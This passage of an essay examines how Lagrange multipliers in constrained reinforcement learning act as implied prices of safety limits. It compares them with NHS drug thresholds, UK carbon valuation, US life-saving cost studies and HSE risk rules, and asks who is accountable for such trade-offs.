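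Another possible cause is a nearly straight stretch of the frontier, where a tiny change in λ can move the best policy from one end of the stretch to the other. Some runs then end with high cost and others with low cost, so a curve through the averages can pass through 25 even though few runs end near it. At the limit of 400, the half-cheetah's average cost is 284 with a standard deviation of 428, which is compatible with this explanation.

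Neither update rule was best in every setting. Among the methods that met the limit on average, the plain update had the highest average return in seven of the sixteen settings, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining setting, the Goal task at a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit.

This comparison could have been more favourable to PID. Spoor and colleagues ran it with one set of constants, 0.0001 for the proportional and integral terms and zero for the derivative term, and they acknowledge that this is PI control. With equal constants, the proportional term is no bigger than one round's addition to the running total. In the PID experiments with the four-legged robot, it was a hundred times as big as that addition.

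The constants are also small. In the Goal task at a limit of 10, PID finished with an average cost of 27.47. Even an excess of about 17.5 in all 1,750 epochs would have raised λ from 1 to only about 4, below the fixed multiplier of 4.67 selected for that limit. Training may have ended before λ settled at a price.

Spoor and colleagues also ask whether developers should train against a stricter limit than they need, since a method that meets the limit on average can still produce individual runs that break it. This would be sensible for safety, but the logged multiplier would then correspond to the stricter limit. On a concave frontier, it would equal or overstate the price at the limit the developer needs.

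Their results allow a rough check of whether the logged λ behaves like a price. Because the frontier is concave, the average slope between two points on it should lie between the multipliers at those points.

| Task | Gain in return | Increase in cost | Return per unit of cost | Logged multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 18.0 | 17.0 | 1.06 | 2.31 and 4.67 |
| Walker | 1,665 | 407 | 4.09 | 0.53 and 1.19 |

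In the Goal task the logged multipliers are at least twice the slope, and in the Walker task they are less than a third of it. The runs are noisy, and discounting may account for some of the mismatch. But the rescaling would explain errors in both directions if β averaged less than 1 in the Goal task and more than 3 in the Walker task. Getting an exchange rate from such a run requires recording both β and λ, or estimating the slope directly.

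Even the slope depends on the training method as well as the task. In a preliminary test on the Circle task, Spoor and colleagues repeated the sweep with another learning algorithm, SAC, and got a frontier with a worse trade-off. Switching algorithms can therefore change the measured trade-off between reward and safety even when the robot and its surroundings stay the same.

### The right price and the wrong behaviour

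Better engineering would fix many of these problems, but it would not help with the monitoring problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. In that task, which has three places, every policy has the same Lagrangian value at the exact multipliers.

The agent must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, and it should spend as much time as it can in R₀. From R₀ it has to move to R₁ or R₂. From either of those it can stay or return to R₀. One solution is to toss a coin at every step to choose between the two available moves. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place, which is the best it can do.

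When multipliers replace the two requirements, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂.

| Multipliers | What the agent does | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Spends half its time in R₀ | At least one of R₁ and R₂ gets less than a third |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stays in R₁ | Never visits R₂ |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stays in R₂ | Never visits R₁ |
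| Both exactly 1 | Anything at all | Every policy earns 1 per step |

The remaining ties don't help. If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is lower, for example, the agent has no reason to visit R₂. Only the last row of the table allows the right policy.

The multipliers are still correct prices. Each extra minute the agent must spend in R₁ leaves it one minute less in R₀, so the price is 1.

Running the update continuously gets round the tie. When the agent neglects R₁, λ₁ rises above 1 and the agent goes there. When it has stayed long enough, λ₁ falls and it leaves. In a simulation, the agent's probability of staying in R₁ jumped between 0 and 1. Neither behaviour was right on its own, but the agent's time in R₁ averaged exactly a third. Similarly, the fleet switches between Medium and Slow when its charge alternates between £10.2m and £15.2m, and its expected deaths average 0.15.

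However, the developer cannot stop the process and keep the last policy. A fleet frozen after round 7 in the earlier table would run Medium permanently and exceed its budget by a third. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a policy that takes λ as one of its inputs, and they keep updating λ after the agent starts work. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements in the long run with probability one and comes close to the best possible reward, with a shortfall proportional to the step size.

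Ordinary training, which adjusts the policy and the multiplier together, switches far more slowly because the network has to relearn its behaviour each time. In one simulation, λ₁ passed 1 at about update 382,000, but the policy didn't change until about update 390,000. The multiplier rose further above 1 because of this delay.

A multiplier used this way is a memory of how far the agent has fallen behind. For R₁, as long as the update never has to cut λ₁ off at zero,

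$$\lambda_{1}=\frac{\eta}{T_0}\sum_{t}\Big(\tfrac13-\mathbb{1}[s_t=R_1]\Big)$$

where T₀ is the number of steps between updates and the last term is 1 when the agent is in R₁ and 0 otherwise. The sum is a debt of unspent time.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a larger example in which the multipliers reflect only debt. Their agent had to watch four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time, and it had no other reward to earn. Since it had nothing to give up, the exact price of every requirement was zero. Yet the multipliers moved as the agent worked, and their averages over time were higher for the requirements that were harder to meet. Someone who read them as prices would wrongly conclude that the agent was giving up reward.

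### Multipliers that vary with the situation

All of these multipliers at least apply one number to a given harm wherever the agent is. Some methods give up even that by replacing the budget for a whole trip with a limit in every state. Each state's limit then has its own multiplier:

$$J_r(\pi)-\sum_s\lambda(s)\,\big(V_c^{\pi}(s)-d\big)$$

V_c(s) is the expected cost from state s onwards. A robot can be in too many states to store a separate λ(s) for each, so a second neural network can learn to output it.

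Suppose a delivery vehicle has the same risk limit everywhere. On an empty ring road at night it meets the limit at full speed, so λ(s) is zero. Outside a school at half past three it has to drive very slowly to meet the limit, and λ(s) might be £30m per expected death. The values differ because the limit costs more profit outside the school, not because anyone has decided that a death on the ring road matters less. If the vehicle is already sliding on ice towards a pedestrian, there may be no action that meets the limit, in which case λ(s) rises to the ceiling the developer has set. A very high λ(s) can therefore mean either that meeting the limit costs a lot of profit or that no action can meet it.

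Such a system has no single multiplier to compare with a regulator's price of £6m. Adding up λ(s) over all states gives roughly what the company would gain per unit by loosening every limit at once, but it does not give the cost of avoiding a death on the ring road or outside the school.

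## Prices implied by limits in health care, carbon policy and safety rules

Governments also set limits first and find out the price later. A health service gets a fixed budget, and a country commits to a level of emissions. Economists have calculated and published the marginal cost of several of these limits, so we can see what officials did once they knew the price.

### What the next pound buys in the NHS

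The fleet company maximises profit under a limit on deaths. The National Health Service (NHS) in England has the opposite problem, because it tries to produce as much health as it can under a limit on money, which the government sets. If H(B) is the most health it can produce with budget B, the multiplier is H′(B), the health gained from one more pound. Health economists usually quote the inverse, which is the cost of one more unit of health:

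$$k=\frac{1}{H'(B)}$$

The unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), meaning one year in full health or an equivalent combination of longer life and better health.

Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in a study of how much the NHS should pay for the health that a new treatment brings, estimated k from differences between local NHS bodies in spending on particular diseases and in deaths from them. They modelled how a change in the overall budget spreads across 23 categories of care, then converted the effect on deaths into QALYs. Their central estimate was £12,936 per QALY at 2008 spending levels, with an 89% probability that the true figure was below £20,000. At the central estimate, another £1m buys about 77 QALYs.

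The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research body partly funded by the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, disputed the result. In *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81*, Barnsley, Karlsberg-Schaffer and Sussex called the work an excellent attempt at a difficult question but rejected its use as a reason to pay less for medicines. OHE (2015) argued that the researchers had to make many strong assumptions because data were scarce. The OHE also employed one of the study's authors, as Claxton and colleagues disclosed. They acknowledge substantial uncertainty in their figure but think it is more likely to be too high than too low.

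The estimate of £12,936 per QALY reflects how the NHS actually spends money, which may differ from the best it could do. *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill, 2026) lists ways of preventing heart disease, such as help with giving up smoking, that typically cost less than £7,000 per QALY and sometimes save money. *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%* (Edwards, 2026) cites research suggesting that £3bn spent on prevention would produce 618,000 QALYs, or about £4,900 each. If the NHS could pay for more prevention by cutting care that costs £13,000 per QALY, it is not getting the most health from its budget, and the estimate is closer to a logged λ than to the optimal λ*. The estimate is still the useful figure for judging a new medicine, because patients lose whatever care managers actually cut to pay for it.

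### The threshold for new medicines

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the NHS in England must fund, normally within three months. If the budget stays the same, the money has to come from other care. NICE's manual therefore sets the most the NHS should pay per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) at the cost of producing a QALY in the care the medicine displaces.

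NICE instead based its threshold, in effect, on the price implied by its own earlier decisions. It had no explicit threshold when it began work in 1999. In 2004 it adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, which reflected its committees' past decisions, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025).

| Cost per QALY | Basis |
|---|---|
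| £12,936 | Claxton and colleagues' estimate for NHS spending |
| £15,000 | Health department's own impact assessments |
| £20,000 to £30,000 | NICE's standard range from 2004 to March 2026 |
| £25,000 to £35,000 | NICE's standard range since 31 March 2026 |
| About £60,000 | VPF of £2.41m spread over 40 years of life |
| £100,000 to £300,000 | NICE's range for ultra-rare diseases |

The £60,000 is only a rough guide to what people would pay. It assumes that a typical road casualty loses 40 years in full health, and the VPF covers more than willingness to pay.

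The gap between £60,000 and £13,000 is a better argument for a bigger health budget than for NICE to pay more. If people value a year of health at £60,000 and the NHS can produce one for £13,000, more spending on the NHS would be worthwhile. While the budget is fixed, paying £60,000 for one QALY from a new medicine means giving up more than four elsewhere. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*. They say a threshold based on displaced care estimates what the health system produces at the margin, not what people would pay, and officials cannot update it by adding inflation.

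### How ministers raised it

On 1 December 2025, the government announced that NICE's standard range would rise to £25,000–£35,000. The increase was part of a deal on medicines with the United States, which had threatened tariffs on imported drugs. NICE (2025) said the change was meant to improve conditions for pharmaceutical companies in the UK. It expected to recommend three to five medicines or new uses of medicines each year on top of about 70.

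At the time, only NICE's board could change the threshold. Eight days after announcing the new range, the government began consulting on whether ministers should be able to set the threshold. The health department argued that NICE could consider only health and social care, whereas elected ministers could also weigh trade and investment and would be accountable for the result.

The Department of Health and Social Care received 203 responses, and 76% opposed its plan to let NICE adopt a change made by ministers without consulting anyone. The department went ahead, and its *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) calls the threshold "a matter of public policy". The new range took effect on 31 March 2026. The UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026) says that the threshold had not changed for more than two decades and that UK medicines would enter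 the United States free of tariffs for at least three years. The government also promised to raise spending on innovative medicines from 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP over ten years.

None of these reasons concerns the care the NHS gives up. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues object that the government offered no evidence that the cost of displaced care had risen. In *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, the OHE calls the increase a step in the right direction but also asks whether the new numbers were based on any evidence.

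*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* notes that the health department uses £15,000 per QALY in its impact assessments. Suppose a medicine adds £1m to NHS costs and just meets a limit of £35,000 per QALY. It produces about 29 QALYs, but at the department's rate, the same money would have produced about 67 elsewhere in the NHS.

Cross and colleagues estimate that the whole deal will cost the English NHS £44.7bn by the end of 2036 and lead to about 229,000 extra deaths unless the government adds to the NHS budget. They put the cost of averting one death through existing services at £153,000, about a sixteenth of the VPF. Part of that gap is probably because NHS patients are older than road casualties and have fewer years to lose.

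The 229,000 figure can be criticised because it comes from a model and refers to average effects, so nobody could identify the people who died, but the same is true of HSE's expected deaths. It matters more whether the NHS budget will grow to cover the deal. When Claxton's team published earlier estimates, a government spokesperson told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the deal would not take essential funding from frontline services. Cross and colleagues reply that the NHS has to pay from allocations made six months before the deal.

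Patients who need the new medicines do benefit. By April 2026, NICE had recommended two medicines under the new threshold range, one for brain cancer and one for a rare stomach cancer. The manufacturers' trade association estimates that 15,000 patients per year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). But since NICE already recommended 91% of the medicines it assessed, much of the extra money may go on higher prices for medicines the NHS would have bought anyway.

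In this case, the government set the budget and academics worked out its marginal price. The threshold moved further from their 2015 estimate eleven years later. The estimate still had some influence, because the health department bases its £15,000 figure on the same research. But when an MP asked for the new threshold's impact assessment, a minister replied that there were no plans to publish it because it contained commercially sensitive information (Department of Health and Social Care, *Drugs*, 2026).

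### A carbon price that follows the target

Until 2009, the British government valued a tonne of greenhouse gas at the damage it would do over its lifetime, using estimates from the Stern Review of the economics of climate change. *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009), from the Department of Energy and Climate Change, replaced this with a price based on a limit on emissions, using the cost of the cuts needed to meet the government's targets.

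*UK carbon markets* (2014) shows the method as a graph. Officials rank the available emission cuts from cheapest to most expensive, find the total cut that the target requires, and read off the cost of the last tonne. That cost is the multiplier on the target, or C′ in Weitzman's notation, whereas the old value was an estimate of B′.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a tonne of emissions does £40 of damage and the target requires cuts costing up to £100 a tonne. Insulating public buildings would cut emissions at £80 a tonne. Officials would reject this proposal if they valued emissions by the damage done, but accept it if they used the value implied by the target. If the country will meet its target either way, they should accept it, because the same tonne would otherwise be cut elsewhere for £100. But the last tonne cut to meet the target still costs £60 more than the damage it prevents,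 and an official who had only the £100 value could not discover this.

The economists who reviewed the change in 2009 disagreed in the same way. Helm (2009), in *Peer Review*, considered the new approach correct for finding the cheapest way to meet the target, but thought the damage estimate was still relevant to efficiency. Watkiss (2009), in *Peer Review of the Proposed Revised Approach to Carbon Valuation*, noted that the government had not based its targets on damage, so a damage-based value could lead it to miss or overshoot them. He accepted the change but had reservations about the method and values. Johnson (2009), in *Review of DECC draft*, also thought some measure of abatement cost was right.

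Hamilton (2009), in *Comments on Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, objected that an appraisal that omits the damage cost is closer to financial than to economic analysis. Helm's distinction largely resolves this objection. A department choosing between boilers and insulation needs the target-based value, while a parliament deciding how strict the target should be needs an estimate of the damage.

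The new method also produced two prices for the same gas. For 2010, the central values were £14 a tonne in industries covered by the European emissions trading scheme and £52 a tonne elsewhere, at 2009 prices. The prices differed because the two parts of the economy had separate targets, even though a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. Moving one tonne of cuts from the rest of the economy to the industries in the scheme would have saved £38. Two fleets with different multipliers could similarly gain by exchanging parts of their limits. The government planned to use a single value after 2030.

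The UK government still bases its carbon values on the cost of cutting emissions. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) explains that the government prefers this method partly because estimates of climate damage are highly uncertain. That is a fair reason for keeping those estimates out of routine appraisals, although the cost of cutting emissions decades from now is also hard to predict.

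Here the government adopted legally binding targets, and its own economists calculated the price. Publishing the price affects which projects departments approve, but it does not automatically affect the targets, because officials take them as given when they calculate the price.

### Five hundred ways to save a life

The best-known collection of prices for saving lives comes from the United States. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995) gathered published economic analyses of measures that reduced the chance of premature death in a particular group of people. They calculated each measure's net cost per year of life saved and, where they could, revised the original estimates to use the same definitions.

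They found 587 interventions. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per life-year. The overall median was $42,000, but Tengs and colleagues found large differences between types of intervention:

| Type of intervention | Median cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxins | $2,800,000 |

The money that saves one life-year through the median toxin control would save about 147 through the median medical intervention. This suggests that the United States was losing lives it could have saved with the same money. *Cost-effectiveness analysis* repeats a claim that the country could double the number of life-years it saved by moving resources to more cost-effective interventions.

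This reading calls for caution because an intervention could enter the collection without being adopted. If an agency studied a rule that would cost $1 billion per life-year and rejected it, the figure would be a price the agency refused to pay. Only adopted measures can reveal the price implied by a decision, and even then the figure for a whole measure is an average, not a marginal price.

The ratio also leaves out benefits other than longer life, such as illness avoided or cleaner rivers. This omission matters most for toxin controls, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The other benefits would have to be worth about $2.78m per life-year saved for the median toxin control to have the same net cost per life-year as the median medical intervention.

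A rule that protects everyone equally could explain much more of the spread. Suppose a factory filter costs $1m and removes a 1-in-10,000 risk of death from each person living nearby. If 200,000 people live there, the filter prevents 20 expected deaths at $50,000 each. If 200 people live there, it prevents 0.02 expected deaths, at $50m per death. A regulator that gave both groups the same protection would produce a thousandfold spread by applying one principle consistently. The spread is evidence of waste only if the aim was to save as many years of life as possible, and some rules have a different aim.

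Mistakes can also exaggerate the spread. The National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank, describes later research on 185 of these interventions and gives school bus seat belts as an example. It reports that fitting belts to 3% of buses would cost $1.6m a year and save one child's life a year, at $2.8m per year of life. These figures cannot all be right. If each child saved lives another 60 years, the cost is about $27,000 per year of life, roughly a hundredth of the stated figure.

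Prices that analysts state openly also vary widely. Vaupel (1981) reviewed 35 policy analyses, of which 24 put an explicit dollar value on a life. Most of those used the earnings a person would lose by dying, and seven used what people would pay to reduce a risk. Among the 20 that gave a single figure, the values ran from $55,000 to $7m. An agency that replaced its limits with a stated price would still have had to choose among values that differed by a factor of more than 100.

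Different authorities set the limits behind the American figures, and Tengs and colleagues later calculated comparable prices from other people's analyses. This makes it hard to tell whether publishing the prices changed any particular rule. It also limits what publication could achieve, because when a regulator relaxes an emissions rule, the savings go to the factory rather than to a hospital.

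## Whether anyone has judged the price that a budget implies

When economists work out the price behind a limit, it is tempting to say that whoever set the limit values a life at that amount. For the delivery company, the claim would be that a budget of 0.15 expected deaths a year shows that the directors think preventing a death is worth £12m. The argument against this has three premises and a conclusion:

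1. The budget, the reward, the cost signal, the environment and the available policies together determine λ*, or a range for it where the frontier has a corner.
2. Whoever chose the budget usually did not know the frontier, and so did not know λ*.
3. A price is someone's judgement only if that person considered it, has reasons for it and answers for it to others.
4. Therefore λ* is usually nobody's judgement.

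The fact that λ* is determined mathematically does not by itself show that nobody has judged it. The regulator's price is also calculated, by multiplying the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) by a disproportion factor (DF), and it can still be a judgement.

Whether budget-setters know the frontier depends on how they set limits in practice. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the limits on risk that regulators use in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries. The review was not systematic, but it suggests that most regulators copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many cap an individual's risk of death at one in a million per year. Few seem to have weighed costs against benefits systematically. Shipping regulators are an exception, because they used airline revenues and safety records to estimate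 how much benefit should outweigh one death.

American rules for rocket launches show how a price can change without anyone considering it. Regulators used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast separately, at 30 in a million each. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million to simplify licensing. The total risk allowed hardly changed, but the marginal prices could, because each limit has its own multiplier and three limits had become one. If reducing the risk from debris cost ten times as much as reducing the risk from gas by the same amount, a launch company could now save money by accepting more risk from debris and less from gas.

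Developers of learning agents can copy limits too. A developer who copies the budget of 25 from SafePO's documentation gets whatever multiplier the task produces.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the account of judgement, especially the requirement that someone considered the price. Without that requirement, the directors' ignorance of the frontier would not matter, and one could say that they had judged £12m without knowing it. The requirement fits how people talk about other decisions. If a council introduces a 20 mph speed limit, a bus route might take 47 seconds longer. The council's decision caused the delay, but nobody on the council judged that 47 seconds was the right delay.

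This doesn't excuse the council. People are often responsible for consequences they never considered, particularly if they could easily have checked, so directors may deserve blame for never asking what their limit cost.

### Two meanings of "artifact"

People might call a multiplier that nobody judged an artifact. The multiplier in a training log is sometimes an artifact in one sense of the word, an arbitrary number that reflects the method more than the thing measured. For example, gradient rescaling can push the multiplier towards 1 regardless of how much reward the agent must give up for safety.

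"Artifact" can also mean a by-product, and λ* is an artifact only in this sense. It is a real sensitivity, but not anyone's valuation. At a budget of 0.15, the fleet would gain £120,000 a year by causing another 0.01 expected deaths, regardless of what software trained it or what its directors believe. The depth of water behind a dam is similar. Engineers chose the dam's height but not the depth at each spot, which can be measured and follows from that height and the shape of the valley.

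The directors could not dismiss a correctly measured λ* of £100m as they could an arbitrary figure, because the company would be giving up profit at that rate. It would still be wrong to report that they value a life at £100m.

### Choosing a limit as choosing a price

An economist might reply with the idea of revealed preference, that people's choices show their values whether or not they have thought about them. A company that stays at a limit of 0.15 turns down £120,000 a year for another 0.01 expected deaths, and declines to give up £120,000 to avoid 0.01. It acts as if it valued each death at £12m, so on this view it chose that price when it chose the limit.

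The inference works if the company really does trade profit against deaths at some rate v. It would then pick the policy with the highest value of

$$J_r(\pi)-v\,J_c(\pi)$$

and wherever the frontier has a single slope, v would have to equal λ*. One way to test this is to see what the company does when the frontier moves. When better route planning cut λ* at 0.15 from £12m to £5m, a company that valued a death at £12m would have switched to Slow every day, but one with a limit of 0.15 stayed where it was. To explain that as a preference, one would have to say that the company's value for a death fell by more than half just as its profits rose, although people usually pay more for safety as they get richer. It is simpler to suppose that the company had a limit and no price.

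Risk researchers debated the same inference decades ago. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using historical data to find the trade-offs between risk and benefit that society had accepted. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues objected in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) that this assumes people understood the risks, had real alternatives and still want what they wanted then. The 76 people they surveyed about 30 activities and technologies generally thought existing risks were too high. The sample was small, but the result shows that people may live with a risk without finding it acceptable.

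Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, adds that people accept courses of action, which bring other consequences along with risks, rather than risks in isolation. The same person might overtake a slow car to save time and put off a trip home until well after the bars close. He also imagines a middle-aged worker and a child who both live beside an industrial plant. The worker chose cheap housing near the gate and avoids a nerve-racking commute. The child's parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. The two may face the same risk, but only the worker made a choice from which anyone could infer a price.

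The argument from revealed preference would be more convincing with a longer record of choices. If a company kept tightening its limit as safety became cheaper, and always stopped at about the same cost per death avoided, it would probably have a price in mind even if it had never written one down.

### Directors who have seen the frontier

Suppose instead that an analyst shows the directors the frontier and explains that their limit costs £12m per expected death avoided at the margin, and they vote to keep the limit. They have now considered the price, and if they also record their reasons and answer for them, it is reasonable to say that they have judged it.

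However, while they have accepted running the fleet at 0.15 with a marginal price of £12m, they may not believe that preventing a death is worth £12m in general. They might, for example, refuse to fit a guard in their warehouse that would cost £9m per expected death avoided, although a general rate of £12m would require them to buy it. They might explain that customers will not trust driverless vehicles unless the vehicles are exceptionally safe, which is a reason for the limit but not for the £12m. Or they might be inconsistent, and seeing both prices could help them notice.

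Their vote also applies only to the frontier they saw. Fischhoff says that HSE has used "tolerable" to describe risks that people accept for the time being, until they can find a more attractive trade-off. If the directors voted to stay at 0.15 when the next reduction cost £12m per death avoided, they haven't decided whether to stay there once better route planning lowers that cost to £5m. In practice they would see only an estimate of the frontier, and if the estimate is wrong, the price they endorsed differs from the one the company pays.

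When British ministers raised the threshold for new medicines, the health department already had an estimate of how much health the money would otherwise buy, but ministers defended the increase by pointing to trade and investment. It is unclear whether they judged the increase to be worth the health that patients would lose or did not consider that loss.

### A convention that someone defends

HSE's disproportion factors of 2 and 10 are rules of thumb, not results of a formula, but HSE publishes them and lets people argue with them. Otherwise, a critic could say that the regulator's price is no more of a judgement than λ*. A developer could also publish λ* and let people argue with it.

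Much of this is right. The £12m figure does not show whether it came from a regulator or a training run, and an inspector who applied a DF of 3 without thinking would have no better claim than the directors to have judged it.

But publishing λ* would not be enough to close the gap. Someone who asks whether £12m is right may be asking whether the frontier really has that slope, or whether a company ought to pay that much. Publishing λ* and the method behind it helps answer only the first question. A DF has no slope to measure, so the only question is whether it is justified. HSE has given its reasons for making the factor rise with the risk. A company can dispute those reasons, and HSE accepts that the courts ultimately decide whether a duty-holder has complied.

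It is harder to say how much scrutiny HSE really gets. It published its principles for inspectors partly for openness, but does not expect the average duty-holder to look at them. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* explains how the regulator makes decisions. Its stated aim is for people to perceive the process as valid, but they might do so even if the process were not valid. HSE's *Evaluation of reducing risks, protecting people* used a telephone survey, interviews and focus groups to find out how far the document had reached and whether it opened decisions to scrutiny.

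A convention can also stay in use after people have forgotten the reasons for it. HSE now describes its 2001 guidelines for inspectors as historical, and the best-known disproportion factors come from a 1987 inquiry. If nobody could still explain why the factor for members of the public at high risk is 10, the regulator's price would be no more of a judgement than an unexamined multiplier.

### Limits that people mean as entitlements

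Some people would say that a limit doesn't need a price, because residents have a right not to face more than, say, a one-in-a-million yearly risk from the fleet. The profit the company could make by exceeding the limit would then be no more relevant than a burglar's profit from breaking in.

Fischhoff describes an American case about vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, in which the court barred the Environmental Protection Agency from considering the cost or feasibility of compliance when setting an acceptable level of risk. An analyst could still calculate the limit's cost per death avoided, but saying that the agency valued a life at that amount would imply that it had weighed cost against risk, which the court had forbidden.

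Somebody still has to give something up to meet the limit. Fischhoff makes this point about limits on individual risk, such as a maximum of one in a million for someone who lives at a plant's boundary for 70 years. He writes that because these limits don't mention benefits, they "seem to deny the existence of tradeoffs", and nobody can evaluate the trade-offs they create.

One can also ask why people are entitled to a risk of no more than one in a million, rather than zero. A defender of the limit could answer that some risk is a normal part of living near other people, and that imposing more than the limit is wrong. This is a real reason for a limit, and it does not depend on an exchange rate between money and lives. But it is harder to maintain if the limit costs £10bn per death avoided and the money could have protected other people.

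Fischhoff rejects fixed limits but keeps the concern for individuals. He would call a technology acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. A single multiplier cannot express that test, because the cost signal adds everyone's deaths together. Suppose a faster route earns the company £200,000 a year and adds 0.01 expected deaths, all among the 1,000 residents of one street. The company gains £20m per expected death, so at a price of £6m per death it would take the route. Each resident faces an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 and gets nothing for it. If each would accept the risk for £20 a year, compensating the street would cost £20,000 a year, a tenth of the gain. In many cost-benefit analyses it is enough that the company could afford this. Fischhoff's test requires the residents to end up better off, so the company would have to pay them or benefit them in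 some other way.

An outsider often can't tell which kind of reasoning produced a limit. Koessler and colleagues point out that the choice between a numerical limit, ALARP and the consent of the people affected may reflect an ethical viewpoint that people rarely state. British practice combines several kinds of reasoning. HSE weighs costs against risks but won't let a company use the comparison to justify an intolerable risk, and *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* adds that society may want to control risks that offend its sense of equity and fairness. An analyst can safely report that loosening any of these limits would gain £12m per expected death, but needs evidence of what the people who set the limit thought before saying that they value a death at £12m.

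### Who owes the reasons

Even if nobody judged the price, people made the choices that produced it. Fischhoff notes that a fixed level of risk appeals to regulators partly because they can settle the value questions when they set it and leave technical staff to monitor compliance mechanically. Similarly, in constrained reinforcement learning, the developer chooses the budget and the cost signal, and the software then trains the policy and adjusts the multiplier.

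Defining the cost signal also requires judgement. A report from the US National Academies gives the example of a hazardous pollutant, which assessors can define narrowly, as dioxins, or broadly, as thousands of organochlorines. Their choice affects how they describe the risk and may affect the final decision. A delivery company makes the same kind of choice when it counts deaths in collisions but not deaths caused by blocked fire engines.

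Under ALARP, an organisation must justify such choices. HSE expects the duty-holder, which it describes as whoever creates the risk, to have evidence that a design reduces risk as low as reasonably practicable. Its inspectors then reach their own judgement. Where the law requires a company to submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting), HSE can reject it, stop further work or ask the company to consider a different option. The company can respond by producing documents, changing the design or spending more money.

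An agent's objective subtracts λ for each unit of cost, which makes the agent more cautious, but the duty to answer to an inspector or a court falls on whoever created the risk. Suppose a delivery vehicle kills someone, and the company tells the court that its agent counted each expected death as a loss of £12m, twice the regulator's price. That may explain how the vehicle chose its speed. But under *Edwards* the owner has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, so the court would still want to know why the company settled on 0.15 and what else it could have done. The company would owe those reasons even if the agent could fluently explain its own behaviour.

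Some agents keep adjusting λ after deployment, so the charge might be £10.2m one day and £15.2m the next. The company could hardly justify each value separately. HSE allows duty-holders to relax or change their controls when circumstances change, as long as risks remain as low as reasonably practicable. The company would therefore have to defend the rule that adjusts λ and the limit the rule enforces.

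Responsibility is harder to assign when one company trains the agent and another runs it. The operator decides where the vehicles go and so helps create the risk, but the developer chose the budget. Unless the developer discloses the budget, the reasons for it and an estimate of the frontier, the operator may have to defend a trade-off that it did not make and cannot examine.

A safety case can keep these reasons together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies lessons from older safety-critical industries to safety cases for advanced AI. Developers in those industries document what they did about each remaining risk, and a "risk owner" or duty-holder decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues want this work to begin early in development, and they warn against "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic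 exercise that rubber-stamps an argument. Directors would risk this if they first saw the multiplier after training and then wrote down why £12m was about right.

A regulator could also take on part of the burden by setting the limit. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk for advanced AI, and observed in 2024 that companies were making these trade-offs implicitly when they decided what to develop and release. If a regulator set the fleet's limit at 0.15, it would have to explain that choice to the public, and the company would have to show the regulator that it complied. Neither would have to justify the implied price of £12m unless someone measured it and asked them to.

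## Measuring the implied price and using it

A developer can measure the price behind a budget d the way the fleet table does, by comparing what the agent earns at two levels of risk. This is more reliable than reading the multiplier from a training log, which also reflects when training stopped and how the software scaled reward and cost. The procedure has four steps:

1. Express the reward in pounds and the cost signal in expected deaths.
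2. Train several agents at a budget below d and several at a budget above it.
3. Freeze the finished policies, run each many times, and record the average profit and the average expected deaths at each budget.
4. Divide the difference in profit by the difference in expected deaths, work out the error, and compare the result with VPF × DF.

Converting the price to deaths is usually the weakest step. A simulator that counted deaths directly would need about 670 fleet-years to produce 100 of them at a rate of 0.15 a year, and the estimated rate would still have a standard error of 10%. Counting collisions and multiplying by the chance that one is fatal is more practical. Suppose the slope is £24,000 per collision. If one collision in 500 kills someone, the price is £12m per expected death, but if one in 250 does, it is £6m. The fatality rate has to come from accident records, since more training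 will not determine it.

Step 3 uses measured deaths because trained agents often miss their budgets. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), agents with a cost limit of 25 exceeded it under both new methods of estimating cost. Tightening the limit reduced both cost and reward, but agents using one of the methods still exceeded 25 in some configurations. Suppose the delivery company trains agents at budgets of 0.10 and 0.20 deaths, but the stricter agents actually cause 0.12 expected deaths and earn £8.14m. Dividing the £0.96m difference in profit by the measured gap of 0.08 deaths gives the correct price of £12m per death, whereas using the intended gap of 0.10 gives £9.6m.

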